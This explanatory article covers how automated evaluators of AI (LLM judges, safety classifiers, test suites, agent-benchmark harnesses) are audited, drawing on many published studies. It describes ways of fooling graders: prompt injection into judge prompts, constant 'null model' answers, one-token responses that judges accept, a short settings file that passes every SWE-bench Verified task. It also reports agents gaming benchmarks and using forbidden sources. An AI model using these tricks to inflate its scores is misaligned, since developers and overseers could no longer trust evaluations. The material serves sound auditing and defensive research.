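# Auditing automated evaluators: how the systems that score AI are tested, and what should prompt a test

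## What is an automated evaluator, and what does it mean to test one?

An automated evaluator is software that scores an AI system's output without a person deciding each case. A developer who wants to know whether a new model writes better code than the old one will usually run both on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. A program then turns the results into a number. Companies use these scores to help decide which version of a model to release, and some training methods use them as the signal the model learns from. The EU's AI Act also uses benchmarks to help decide which general-purpose models carry systemic risk (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, 2025). Benchmark results have affected funding too. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) links a long funding drought in AI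 to a poor showing on a speech-to-text benchmark in 1987, and the deep-learning boom to the ImageNet image-classification benchmark in 2012.

Because so much depends on the score, the software that produces it also needs testing. Evaluating an evaluator is called meta-evaluation. Eriksson and colleagues reviewed about 100 publications critical of benchmarks and concluded that benchmarks need as much scrutiny as the models they measure.

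### Four kinds of evaluator

A test suite is a set of small programs that run a piece of code and check that it behaves as it should. The coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified uses test suites to grade AI agents, which are models that can edit files and run commands on their own. It gives the agent a bug report from a popular Python project. According to Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, the agent's repair passes only if it makes the failing tests succeed without breaking any others.

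A grading script checks an answer, or the state a system has left a computer in, against a stored condition. In OSWorld, where agents operate a whole desktop computer, scripts check files, application settings and databases once the agent has finished. Most grading scripts are far simpler and only compare a short answer with the correct one. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and found that 81.3% used this exact matching, 17.1% used a language model as judge and 13.0% used human ratings (a benchmark can use several methods). Their sample ends in 2024, so the share using model judges has probably grown since.

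An LLM judge is a language model that grades another model's output, usually against a list of criteria called a rubric. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used one, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, to grade the medical summaries that Google's search engine generates. The judge received each summary with a single criterion, which described something the summary should include or leave out, and decided whether the summary met it.

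A reward model is trained to predict which of two responses people would prefer. It gives each response a score, which developers use to train other models or to pick the best of several drafts. A simple test is to show it two responses to the same request, one that people chose and one that they rejected, and check whether the chosen one scores higher. The benchmark RewardBench consists of such pairs.

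Each of these evaluators works inside a harness, the code and environment that run the AI system on the tasks and collect the score. Faults in the harness corrupt the score just as grading faults do.

### Why people cannot grade everything

Most of these programs imitate careful human grading, which is slow. PaperBench, a benchmark from OpenAI, tests whether agents can replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, and its rubrics contain 8,316 pass-or-fail items. In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) found that grading a single attempt could take an expert tens of hours. They ran 646 attempts. Even at ten hours each, grading them all would take one expert more than three years of full-time work, whereas their LLM judge cost about $66 per attempt. Grading the medical summaries by hand would also be slow. *Does the Citation Matter?* covers 3,474 summaries and 41,180 criteria,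 and at one minute per criterion, a physician would need nearly 700 hours.

People grade a sample and software grades the rest. In *SciIntBench* (2026), a test of whether models go along with requests that breach research integrity, two LLM judges graded more than 20,500 responses. Three people independently labelled 1,000 responses, 200 for each of the five ways the benchmark words its requests, so that the sample could reveal a weakness in the judges confined to one kind of wording. The judges agreed with the people least on the covert requests, where the people also agreed least with one another.

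### What the score stands for

An evaluator gives a proxy score, a number that stands in for true quality. True quality is whatever people want to know, and it is usually expensive or slow to observe. The score can differ from true quality even when the evaluator works exactly as its designers intended. *Research Update* (2025), from METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI agents, examined agents' work on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The code often did what the task required, but the projects could not have used it as it stood because of poor test coverage, formatting or general quality. A test suite would have passed much of this code. Whether the suite would have been wrong depends on whether its score is supposed to show that the code runs or that a maintainer would accept it.

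True quality is hard to observe, so auditors compare the evaluator's verdicts with the best available stand-in, gold labels, which are trusted verdicts that usually come from careful human review. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, had two separate groups of physicians (90 and 45) decide whether the same responses met the same criteria, and the groups did not always agree. The same automated judge scored 0.844 against the first group and 0.808 against the second, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Small differences between evaluators' scores may therefore reflect who did the labelling more than how good the evaluators are.

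### Two errors and a worked example

A pass/fail evaluator can make two kinds of error. It can pass an output that should fail (a false acceptance) or fail one that should pass (a false rejection). Anthropic describes a false rejection in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. If a task asks for a script without saying where to save it, but the tests look in one particular place, they will fail a correct script saved anywhere else.

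Two rates summarise these errors. Sensitivity is the share of good outputs that the evaluator passes, and specificity is the share of bad outputs that it fails. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 200 are good, and a judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.9.

| Gold label | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Bad | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Total | 260 | 740 | 1,000 |

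A judge can agree with the gold labels on most answers and still produce a badly wrong score. The judge here agrees on 900 answers, or 90%, but it passes 260 answers when it should pass 200, and only 180 of those 260 (69%) deserve to pass. The model's score is therefore 26% when it should be 20%. The score is too high because bad answers outnumber good ones, so a 10% error rate produces 80 false acceptances among the 800 bad answers but only 20 false rejections among the 200 good ones. Because of the same imbalance, a program that failed every answer without reading it would still agree with the gold labels 80% of the time.

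The general rule, which Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, set out, is

expected pass rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate + (1 − specificity).

With the numbers above this is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.26. The direction of the error depends on how good the model is. This particular judge overstates any model whose true rate is below 50% and understates any model above it, so that a model with 90% good answers would score 82%. (Anyone who knows the two error rates can run the formula backwards and correct the score.)

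*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) shows that an evaluator multiplies the true difference between two models by exactly the factor in brackets, 0.8 here. Models with true rates of 20% and 30% score 26% and 34%, so the gap narrows from ten points to eight but the order stays the same. The order can change if the judge's error rates differ between the models. For example, a weaker model might give only 15% good answers, but its bad answers might be convincing enough to lower the judge's specificity on them to 0.8. It would then score 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.85, or 30.5%, which is higher than the 26% scored by the model with a true rate of 20%.

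Gaming, or getting a high proxy score without doing the intended task, has this effect whether or not anyone intends it. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. An error rate that an auditor measured on last year's outputs may therefore be too low for a model whose training has since pushed it towards whatever the evaluator accepts. In PaperBench, Starace and colleagues found that agents had used forbidden sources, such as the original authors' code, in 10 of the 646 runs, and set those scores to zero.

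Collot and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, also report a real case with an imbalance like that of the worked example. Of 1,000 model outputs, 83 violated a safety policy, and the judge had to flag them. One candidate judge agreed with the gold labels about 90% of the time, but only 47 of the 116 outputs it flagged were violations, and it missed the other 36. A second candidate agreed 85% of the time and caught 63 of the 83. Collot and colleagues prefer the second because it has a higher balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity), 0.81 against 0.75, and so preserves more of the true difference between models. That makes it the better judge for comparing models, but the first is better for estimating the number of violations from the raw count, because its 116 flags are closer to 83 than the second judge's 196.

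### Reliability and validity

An evaluator is reliable if it gives the same verdict every time it scores the same output, and valid if that verdict is right. Test suites and grading scripts are mostly reliable because the same code usually gives the same result on the same input. The misplaced Terminal-Bench script, for example, would fail on every run. LLM judges are less consistent. A language model chooses its words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that a judge agreed with itself 86% of the time at a temperature of 1.0. Different judge models agreed with each other only 76% of the time. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), Qwen 3 was the most consistent judge on one common benchmark, but it gave the same verdict on all three runs in only 61.3% of cases.

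Repeating the run and taking the majority verdict removes some of this noise, but not a bias that pushes every run the same way. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) points out that a judge that always picked the first answer would be perfectly repeatable but useless. The paper collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 LLM judges at temperature 0, where a model's output varies least. One judge, Qwen 3 8B, scored 0.992 out of 1 for stability on repetition but had a strong position bias. When it was shown pairs of answers in both orders, one of the two positions won about 69% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from a judge indifferent to order.

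The vocabulary is not settled. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) draws the same distinction in a study of two small open-weight judges, but its title uses "reliability" to mean agreement with human raters, which is closer to validity as the term is used here.

Validity also has a wider sense, called construct validity, which psychologists developed for tests of things that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports claims about the thing it is meant to measure. For example, the benchmark GSM8K uses grade-school word problems to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. Even if its script marked every answer correctly, people could still doubt whether the total measures reasoning. Of the articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 53.4% offered some evidence on construct validity.

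### Ways to audit an evaluator

The idea of testing an evaluator is much older than language models. Michael Scriven (2009), in *Meta-Evaluation Revisited*, recalls that he invented the term meta-evaluation for a report to the Urban Institute, which had commissioned evaluations of several housing projects and found that it could not compare them. His first article on the subject appeared in 1969. Meta-evaluation differs from meta-analysis, a statistical method for combining the results of many studies, in that it can examine a single evaluation and need not involve numbers. Researchers now use the term in AI as well, and *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) defines it as assessing the quality of the evaluator.

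An audit is a deliberate search for an evaluator's errors. In an audit by review, people read the tasks, the scoring code and the records of what the AI system did. Review is slow, but it can find faults that nobody thought to measure. For example, Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task on the benchmark τ2-bench because it found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the customer a better result than the task's author had foreseen. Scriven advises reviewers to start with an evaluation's basic assumptions, because reviewers who go line by line may miss that it measured the wrong thing.

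A statistical audit compares many verdicts with gold labels, or with the evaluator's own verdicts after a change that shouldn't matter, such as swapping the order of two answers. Starace and colleagues built a set of human-graded attempts for this purpose. Their judge scored 0.83 on F1, a measure that penalises both false alarms and misses, while random guessing scored 0.49. Statistical audits give error rates, which review rarely does, but the rates hold only for the kind of output in the sample, and mistakes in the gold labels make them less accurate.

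An audit by attack, also called red-teaming the evaluator, tests outputs that no ordinary sample contains. The auditor tries to get a good score for work that does not deserve one, such as an empty answer or a program that prints the expected result without computing it. One success proves that the evaluator has a flaw, but it is little evidence of how often AI systems will find that flaw. Scriven's advice on choosing a meta-evaluator fits this kind of audit well. He recommends a "smart enemy" over a friend, because an enemy has more reason to find fault.

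Auditing takes expert time, which automated evaluators are meant to save, and no team can audit every evaluator continuously. A trigger is an observed signal that starts an audit under a rule the team set beforehand. The main candidates are repeated gaming, scores that stall or reach the benchmark's ceiling, and a falling correlation between the proxy score and the real outcome.

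## How are language models that act as judges audited?

An audit of an LLM judge can proceed in four steps. The auditor measures the judge's errors on outputs that people have labelled, checks whether its verdicts change when irrelevant features of those outputs are changed, tests it on outputs from other models and situations, and finally attacks it with inputs designed to fool it. A judge that does well at one step can fail badly at the next.

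Many published audits deal with safety judges, which decide whether a model's answer to a dangerous request is harmful. Researchers use these judges to study jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model give answers it was trained to refuse. The attack success rate is the share of requests for which a jailbreak gets an answer the judge marks as harmful. False acceptances, where the judge passes a harmful answer, lower this rate and make the model look safer than it is, while false rejections, where the judge fails a harmless answer, raise it and make the jailbreak look more effective than it is.

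### Measuring errors against gold labels

Comparing a judge's verdicts with gold labels shows how often it errs and in which direction. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared two types of safety judge on 596 human-labelled outputs from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. A classifier trained for the task caught 97.4% of the harmful outputs, but about one in six of its flags was a false alarm. Three general chat models prompted to grade the same outputs tended instead to miss harmful ones. The same jailbreak would therefore tend to look more successful when judged by the classifier than by the chat models.

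Overall accuracy doesn't show whether a judge's errors are mostly missed harmful outputs or false alarms. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested four open safety judges on 100 outputs, half of them harmful, and took the majority verdict of three people as the correct answer. ShieldGemma was right 70% of the time. It missed half of the harmful outputs but wrongly flagged only 10% of the harmless ones. HarmBench's own classifier was right 83% of the time, and most of its errors were false alarms. It wrongly flagged 22% of the harmless outputs and missed 12% of the harmful ones. The other two judges, LLaMA Guard 3 and WildGuard, were right 92% and 93% of the time.

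Small samples leave a lot of doubt about these rates. If a judge misses 5 of 50 harmful outputs, its measured miss rate is 10%, but the true rate could plausibly be between about 4% and 21%. With 50 misses in 500, the range narrows to about 8% to 13%. An auditor who wants to compare two good judges needs hundreds of labelled examples of each kind.

### Changing what should not matter

Once the auditor has a labelled sample, they can reword the outputs without changing the meaning. The correct verdict stays the same, so a change in the judge's verdict suggests a bias. For judges that compare two answers, the simplest test is to swap the order of the answers. Norman and colleagues found position bias this way.

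LLM judges can also be biased towards long answers. AlpacaEval 2.0, a leaderboard on which an LLM judge compares each model's answers with a reference model's, adjusts its results to offset this bias. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) calls the adjusted figure the length-controlled win rate. The leaderboard's documentation, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, warns that automatic evaluators may also favour style over factual accuracy.

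To test the effect of style, Eiras and colleagues had a language model rewrite their 100 outputs as bullet points, as a news report and as a story. A human annotator's labels for the rewritten versions matched the original labels at least 99% of the time, so the rewriting had hardly changed how harmful the outputs were. Yet the story style raised the share of harmful outputs missed from 12% to 36% for HarmBench's classifier, from 50% to 70% for ShieldGemma and from 2% to 12% for WildGuard. LLaMA Guard 3 did not miss more, but its false alarm rate rose from 12% to 18%. Bullet points slightly improved every judge's accuracy.

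The sample contained only 50 harmful outputs, so the largest of these effects, 24 percentage points, comes from just 12 of them. WildGuard's rise comes from five. The experiment is good evidence that style can change verdicts, but it gives only a rough idea of how much style changes them in general.

An answer's tone can also bias a judge. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested 11 LLM judges and found that apologetic wording alone could skew their preferences by up to 98%. A model that apologises often could therefore rank as safer than one that gives equally harmful answers without apologising. Larger judges were not consistently more resistant than smaller ones.

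Software can run many of these tests automatically. RAND's Judge Reliability Harness is an open-source tool that changes the format, wording and length of outputs and checks whether the judge's verdicts stay the same. It also includes a label-flipping test. Paper Notes' *Judge Reliability Harness*, a summary of the work, reports that the developers tested four judges on four benchmarks and found none that was reliable throughout.

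### Moving to new models and new kinds of output

Developers usually validate a judge on one fixed set of outputs, and other people then use it on quite different ones. Testing the judge on the new outputs shows whether the measured error rates still hold. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a large test of this kind, concludes that safety judges do only slightly better than chance on the outputs that jailbreaks produce.

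The study used 100 of HarmBench's 400 harmful requests. Its victim models (the models under attack) were Gemma-3-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model and Qwen-3-32B. It attacked each of them in five ways:

- Direct prompting sends the request unchanged, many times over.
- GCG adds a string of characters to the request and searches for a version that makes the model start to comply.
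- GCG-REINFORCE runs a similar search but uses a judge's verdicts as feedback.
- Best-of-N makes random changes to the characters of the request, up to 10,000 times, and keeps the answer most likely to be harmful according to a judge.
- PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite the request repeatedly.

An existing judge, StrongREJECT, then screened the answers, and people labelled only those it had marked as harmful. The research team labelled 2,370 answers and paid annotators labelled 4,272, for a total of 6,642. The annotators first passed a ten-question quiz. The team later checked 90 of their labels and agreed with 95%. Each answer got a harm rating from 1 to 5, and a rating of 3 or more counted as harmful. The rating depended on whether the model had complied, so instructions for something dangerous counted as harmful even if they would not have worked.

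For the main test, the team selected 2,746 of these answers, half of them harmful, so that a judge that always gave the same verdict would score 50%. Four other judges graded them: Aegis-Guard, HarmBench's classifier, JailJudge and LlamaGuard-3. The team studied three kinds of change, which it calls shifts.

Judges' accuracy depended on the combination of attack and victim model. On answers to direct prompting, HarmBench's classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and up to 58% for the large Gemma model. Answers from the smaller victim models were slightly harder to judge on average. An auditor therefore can't assume that a judge tested on one attack and one model will be as accurate when the same attack is used on another model.

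Accuracy also varied between requests and between categories of harm, which could bias a safety benchmark towards the kinds of harm its judge detects easily. The paper suggests, for instance, that subtle propaganda may be harder to detect than explicit violence.

Making the judges stricter or more lenient did not solve the problem. To test this, the team calculated the probability that JailJudge would score a randomly chosen harmful answer higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, which would be 0.5 for a judge that guessed. On Llama-3.1-8B's answers, the probability ranged from 0.48 for GCG-REINFORCE to 0.64 for GCG, so no cut-off would have separated the two groups well. Averaging several judges' scores did not help much either, because they made some of the same errors.

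### What the flagged answers can show

The 17 March 2026 version of *A Coin Flip for Safety* swaps two percentages. It reports that people judged 1,437 answers harmful and 5,205 harmless, but gives the shares as 78% and 22% instead of 22% and 78%. The counts fit the paper's statement that there were fewer answers at each higher level of harm, so the error is probably only in the percentages. The error matters because StrongREJECT had marked all of these answers as harmful, which means people disagreed with nearly four out of five of its flags, even though they used a fairly broad definition of harm.

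How the team chose the sample also affects the headline result. StrongREJECT had flagged every answer in the balanced set, so it would have scored exactly 50% there however accurate it was elsewhere. Other judges that make similar mistakes would also score close to 50%. The sample also leaves out the easy cases. Most jailbreak attempts end in a refusal or an irrelevant answer, which a judge usually classifies correctly.

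The first judge that Collot and colleagues tested was about 90% accurate even though most of its flags were wrong, and StrongREJECT may be similar. If it flagged 100 of 1,000 ordinary answers, 22 of them correctly, and the other 900 were all harmless, it would be 92.2% accurate. This may partly explain the gap between the paper's findings and the high agreement with people that earlier tests reported. The low share of correct flags still matters for jailbreak research, because only flagged answers count towards an attack's success.

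The study provides little evidence of how much harm StrongREJECT missed. Nobody labelled the answers it had passed, since most would have been obvious refusals and labelling them would have used up the budget. To estimate how much harm a judge misses, an auditor could label a small random sample of the passed answers, though this would be slow if very few of them are harmful.

### Correcting the attack success rate

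Even rare false alarms can inflate the attack success rate, because researchers usually count an attack as successful if the judge flags any of its attempts. If a judge wrongly flags one in every 1,000 harmless answers, an attack that makes 1,000 attempts at each request would get at least one false alarm on about 63% of requests, even if the victim model never complied. Best-of-N can make 10,000 attempts at each request. GCG-REINFORCE may exploit the judge more directly, since it uses the judge's verdicts to guide its search.

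*A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects for this by multiplying the attack success rate by the judge's precision, the share of its flags that are correct. For example, a reported rate of 80% and a precision of 0.25 would give a corrected rate of 20%. In the paper's leading example, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before the correction and the lowest afterwards. Ranking attacks by their uncorrected rates could therefore lead researchers to prefer the one that produces the most false alarms.

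The correction removes false alarms but does not add back the harmful answers that the judge missed. When the rate is a share of all answers, the full correction is

true rate = reported rate × precision ÷ recall,

where recall is the share of harmful answers that the judge flags. If the reported rate is 50%, precision 0.5 and recall 0.8, the true rate is about 31%, while precision alone would give 25%. The study can't estimate recall because it has no labels for the answers that StrongREJECT passed. Precision also depends on how many of the answers are harmful in the first place, so researchers need to measure it separately for each attack and victim model.

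The paper also recommends collecting several flagged answers for each request instead of stopping at the first. If the judge's errors were independent, the probability that at least one of N flagged answers is truly harmful would be 1 − (1 − precision)^N. At a precision of 0.22, this is 22% for one answer, 71% for five and 92% for ten. But the errors are unlikely to be independent. If something about a request regularly misleads the judge, all ten flags could be wrong.

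These data are less clear on whether further attack effort makes answers more harmful. Human harm ratings stayed roughly level as the attacks progressed, but the sample contained only flagged answers. This screening had already removed most of the refusals, so the sample could not show an attack turning refusals into harmful answers. The paper's appendix acknowledges that the screening probably contributed to the level ratings.

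The team released two datasets. ReliableBench contains the 41 requests on which the judges did best. Limiting the test to these raised the judges' average accuracy to 70%, from a starting point that the paper gives as 57% in one place and 53% in another. Some of this gain may be luck, because the team chose the requests using the same accuracy figures it then reported. Dropping difficult requests also narrows what the benchmark measures, so a model could look safe on ReliableBench while doing badly on the kinds of harm that judges find hard to recognise.

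JudgeStressTest contains 971 answers that at most one of the four judges classified correctly. It can expose weaknesses that a new judge shares with those four, but comparing the new judge's score with theirs would be unfair because the team chose answers that most of them had misclassified.

### Attacking the judge

The last step mainly looks for false acceptances. Eiras and colleagues changed the outputs in their set in three ways, leaving the harmful content in place. One change added text asking the judge for a safe verdict, one added a long harmless answer at the end, and one added harmless answers at both ends. The table gives the share of harmful outputs that each judge missed after these changes.

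| Judge | Original | Request for a safe verdict | Harmless text at the end | Harmless text at both ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 12% | 24% | 12% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 50% | 28% | 90% |
| LLaMA Guard 3 | 4% | 6% | 8% | 28% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 2% | 100% | 100% |

WildGuard had been the most accurate judge on the original outputs, but under two of the attacks it judged every output safe. The paper's abstract says that attacks fooled "some judges" completely, but in these results only WildGuard missed every harmful output. HarmBench's classifier looks the most robust in the table, but it missed 94% of the harmful outputs when Eiras and colleagues added much longer harmless text. A judge's ranking can therefore depend on how strong an attack the auditor uses.

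In *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) built RobustJudge, a framework for running such tests on a larger scale. Its latest version covers 15 attacks, 8 defences and 13 judge models, with tasks that include translation, summarising, coding and mathematics. The team had an older language model write deliberately poor answers, which people checked, and then used the attacks to try to get those answers a better result than they deserved.

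The most effective attack combined several simpler ones. Li and colleagues report that on translation it succeeded 94.55% of the time when the judge scored a single answer, and 51.06% of the time when the judge had to choose between the poor answer and a good reference answer. The two rates measure different things, because in the comparison test an attack succeeds whenever the judge fails to choose the reference. A judge that picked at random would therefore produce a 50% success rate. The comparison rate also includes mistakes the judge would have made without an attack.

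Success is easier to achieve when the judge scores a single answer. For each answer Li and colleagues calculate

net gain = (change in the judge's score ÷ 10) − change in measured quality,

and any gain above zero counts as a success. For translation, another program measures quality, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the added text lowers measured quality by 0.05 and the judge's score stays the same, the attack has succeeded by this definition. The size of the gain is thus as important as the success rate. Attacks on GPT-5 succeeded 82.82% of the time on average, but the mean gain was 0.118, equivalent to a little over one point on a ten-point scale. That could reorder two similar models on a leaderboard but would rarely make a terrible answer look excellent.

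In the comparison test, attacks worked 74.0% of the time on summaries of code and 69.6% on summaries of text, but only about 30% of the time on logic, mathematics and factual knowledge. Li and colleagues suggest that judges are harder to mislead when a task has a clear right answer. But within mathematics, the rate ranged from 6.8% for one judge to 60.0% for another.

### The effect of the prompt template

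A judge's prompt template is the fixed text that contains its instructions and marks where the answers go. Changing the template can alter a judge's resistance to attack more than changing the model. Li and colleagues tried the same attack on the judge Mistral-7B with different templates. It succeeded 37.5% of the time with a plain template and 96.25% of the time with the one from Arena-Hard, an automatic benchmark. For Llama-3.1-8B, the Arena-Hard template was the safest of the three standard ones. The attack never succeeded with it, but succeeded 73.33% of the time with one from Google. An audit result therefore applies to a model and template together, and a team that edits the template needs to test the judge again.

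Li and colleagues also searched for a better template by changing one part at a time and keeping the version that best resisted an attack. Mistral-7B's average failure rate over three attacks fell from 61.67% with the Arena-Hard template to 17.5% with the new one. But OpenChat 3.5, the judge they had used in the search, failed more often with the new template (6.11%) than with Arena-Hard's (2.08%), although they describe the new template as consistently better.

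The defences that substantially reduced attacks also interfered with the scoring of honest answers. On translation, the attacks succeeded about 60% of the time without any defence. Breaking the text into different fragments before the judge read it cut this to 17%, but the judge kept only 30% of its usefulness on honest answers. Using another language model to detect attacks cut the rate to 27%, but that model accepted only two-thirds of honest answers. Adding a warning to the judge's prompt preserved normal scoring but did almost nothing against the attacks. Auditors should therefore test a defence on honest answers as well as on attacks, because a judge that rejects nearly everything will look secure if it is tested only on attacks.

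None of these tests involved an attacker who knew which defence was in place, and Li and colleagues leave this stronger form of attack to future work.

### Answers with no content

In the best-known attack on automatic leaderboards, from 2024, Zheng and colleagues built a "null model", a program that returned the same irrelevant text whatever the question. It achieved a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, where the best verified model had 57.5%. It scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto, compared with 82.6 for the best model, and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench, compared with 8.96. A version of GPT-4 was the judge on all three.

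A constant answer written only to persuade the judge that it was good won less than 1% of comparisons. The successful version imitated the layout of the judge's prompt, so that the judge treated part of the answer as instructions. This version had a win rate of 76.8% on AlpacaEval 2.0, and an automated search for a better opening raised the rate further. Zheng and colleagues didn't need the benchmark's questions, because an opening developed on other public questions also worked there. The adjustment for length favoured the null model's short answer and raised its final win rate, which would otherwise have been 76.9%.

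The leaderboards have since changed. SourcePulse's *arena-hard-auto by lmarena* describes a second version of Arena-Hard with new questions, an adjustment for style, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 as judges. Arena, which ranks models by human votes, now also has an automatic scorer called AutoEval, a reward model trained on millions of those votes. Arena claims that AutoEval predicts human preferences 8–10% more accurately than leading LLM judges. A new judge may resist the old text, but greater accuracy on ordinary answers doesn't prove that it will. An auditor would have to repeat the search for a constant answer against each new judge.

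Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a simpler form of the weakness in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. They were training a model with an LLM judge that compared the model's answers with the correct ones. The training collapsed when the model began to produce only short phrases that would normally introduce a solution, because the judge accepted them as correct. The team then tested ten responses of this sort, including single punctuation marks and a blank space, on a range of judges.

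On one set of questions, Llama-3-70B accepted the most successful of these responses 79.7% of the time. The highest rate for any one response was 28.9% with GPT-4o, 4.1% with Claude 4 and 3.4% with OpenAI's o1, though o1's rate reached 10.8% on another set. Even low rates can matter in training, because a model may produce a phrase more and more often once the judge has rewarded it. GPT-4o's rate is also a problem because some researchers use its verdicts as gold labels when they evaluate other judges.

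Zhao and colleagues largely fixed the problem by retraining. They took 20,000 solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled these fragments as wrong and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. The two resulting judges accepted the test responses at rates mostly close to zero, though the larger one still accepted one response 5.1% of the time on one set of questions. The smaller judge also agreed closely with people on ordinary answers, so it had not simply learned to reject more. Asking a judge to reason before deciding, or taking a majority vote over several runs, did not reliably help and sometimes made the problem worse. Leaving the question out of the prompt, so that the judge saw only the correct answer and the response, reduced the problem substantially.

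## How is a benchmark's scoring code red-teamed?

An auditor red-teams a benchmark's scoring code by attacking it with the abilities an agent has when it takes the benchmark. An agent can create files, install programs and change settings, often on the same machine that later calculates its score. This makes agent benchmarks more exposed than LLM judges, which an attacker can reach only through the text they read.

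In SWE-bench Verified, an agent could pass tasks without repairing any code. The harness puts the agent's submitted repair into a container (a sealed-off software environment that holds the project's code) and runs the project's tests. It first restores the test files it knows about, so an agent can't pass by editing them, but it leaves any new files the agent has added. The test runner automatically loads certain settings files, which can contain code that changes how it reports results. An agent could therefore add one short file to its repair and make every test appear to pass. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a nine-line file that made all 500 tasks pass this way. Better tests would not have prevented this, because the harness accepts results from a container that the agent can change.

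### Eight classes of flaw

Wang and colleagues, a team at UC Berkeley, reviewed reported cases of gaming and sorted the causes into eight classes:

- Isolation failure: the agent and the grader share an environment. In SkillsBench, a test of coding skills, the agent can replace the testing program before the grader runs it.
- Answers shipped with the test: the agent can reach the correct answers. NetArena, a benchmark on managing computer networks, publishes 5,000 questions and their answers in its public code repository.
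- Code execution in the grader: the grader runs text from the agent as program code. AgentBench, a collection of varied agent tasks, did this with some answers to its database questions.
- Prompt injection: the agent's answer can contain instructions to an LLM judge. WebArena, which tests agents on websites, pasted answers into its judge's prompt with nothing to separate them from the real instructions.
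- Weak string matching: the grader accepts answers that only resemble the right one. WebArena passed some answers if they contained the correct number anywhere, so a long list of numbers could pass.
- Gaps in the scoring logic: the grader gives credit without checking the work. Terminal-Bench passed a run if none of its test results was a failure, which was also true of a run with no results.
- Trust in untrusted output: the grader accepts a result that the agent could have written. FrontierSWE, a set of very long programming tasks, reads the score from a file in a folder open to the agent.
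- Excessive permissions: the agent can do things that the task doesn't require. AgentBench's database tasks ran in a container that could control other containers on the same computer.

The last class rarely breaks a benchmark on its own, but it makes other flaws worse. In AgentBench, code that an agent inserted into the grader could have changed the score and also taken over the host computer.

The classes overlap, so counts of flaws in each are rough. The paper uses the SWE-bench Verified flaw as its example of isolation failure, but its main table lists the benchmark under trust in untrusted output. An appendix also lists gaps in the benchmark's scoring logic.

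### Checklists for reviewers

Wang and colleagues turned the eight classes into the Agent-Eval Checklist, 30 yes-or-no checks for people who build benchmarks. Six of its seven groups cover isolation, the handling of agents' input, LLM judges, answer matching, scoring logic and permissions. For example, a reviewer checks that the grading code runs outside the agent's container and that crashed tasks still count in the total. For the seventh group, the reviewer reads the scoring code as an attacker would, considering what would happen if the agent controlled each input, and also attacks the whole system.

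One of the easiest checks is to run a null agent, which gives an empty response to every task. If it scores above zero, the scoring code gives credit for empty responses on some tasks.

An older checklist, the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, covers more kinds of error. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduced it and studied 17 widely used benchmarks. The first part, task validity, requires that an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to measure. The second, outcome validity, requires that the grader passes an attempt if and only if the agent completed the task. The third part covers reporting, including whether developers disclose known weaknesses and compare results with simple baselines.

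Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten benchmarks. Seven had problems with task validity, seven with outcome validity, and all ten with reporting. In τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, 38% of the airline tasks are impossible by design, such as changing a ticket that the airline doesn't allow customers to change. For these tasks, the grader only checks that the bookings are unchanged, so an agent that does nothing passes all of them and scores 38%, higher than the 35% scored by an agent built on GPT-4o.

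Other flaws inflated the scores of agents that were making a real attempt. KernelBench, which asks agents to write programs for graphics processors, tested the programs on random numbers but never varied the shape of the data or its layout in memory. This overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points. In CVE-Bench, a test of whether agents can exploit security holes in web applications, one check looked for a delay command in the database's log without confirming that the database had carried it out. Fixing the problems the checklist exposed lowered CVE-Bench's overestimate by 33 points.

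The checklist also catches false rejections, which an attacker looking for undeserved passes has no reason to report. In OSWorld, 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks had broken because websites had changed since the benchmark's release, and one agent's score on that section was 28 points too low. Zhu and colleagues recommend writing a program that solves the tasks correctly and confirming that it passes all of them. Also running a null agent, which submits an empty solution and should pass none, gives a quick test for both kinds of error.

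### Building a hack to prove a flaw

Someone has to work through a checklist for each new benchmark and each revision. Wang and colleagues therefore automated the work with BenchJack, which guides a coding agent (Anthropic's Claude Code in their experiments) through three stages.

The agent first maps the harness by finding the program that starts an evaluation, the scoring code, the stored answers and any LLM judge. It notes each point where something the agent under test produced reaches the grader. It also lists every task so it can later record which ones a flaw affects.

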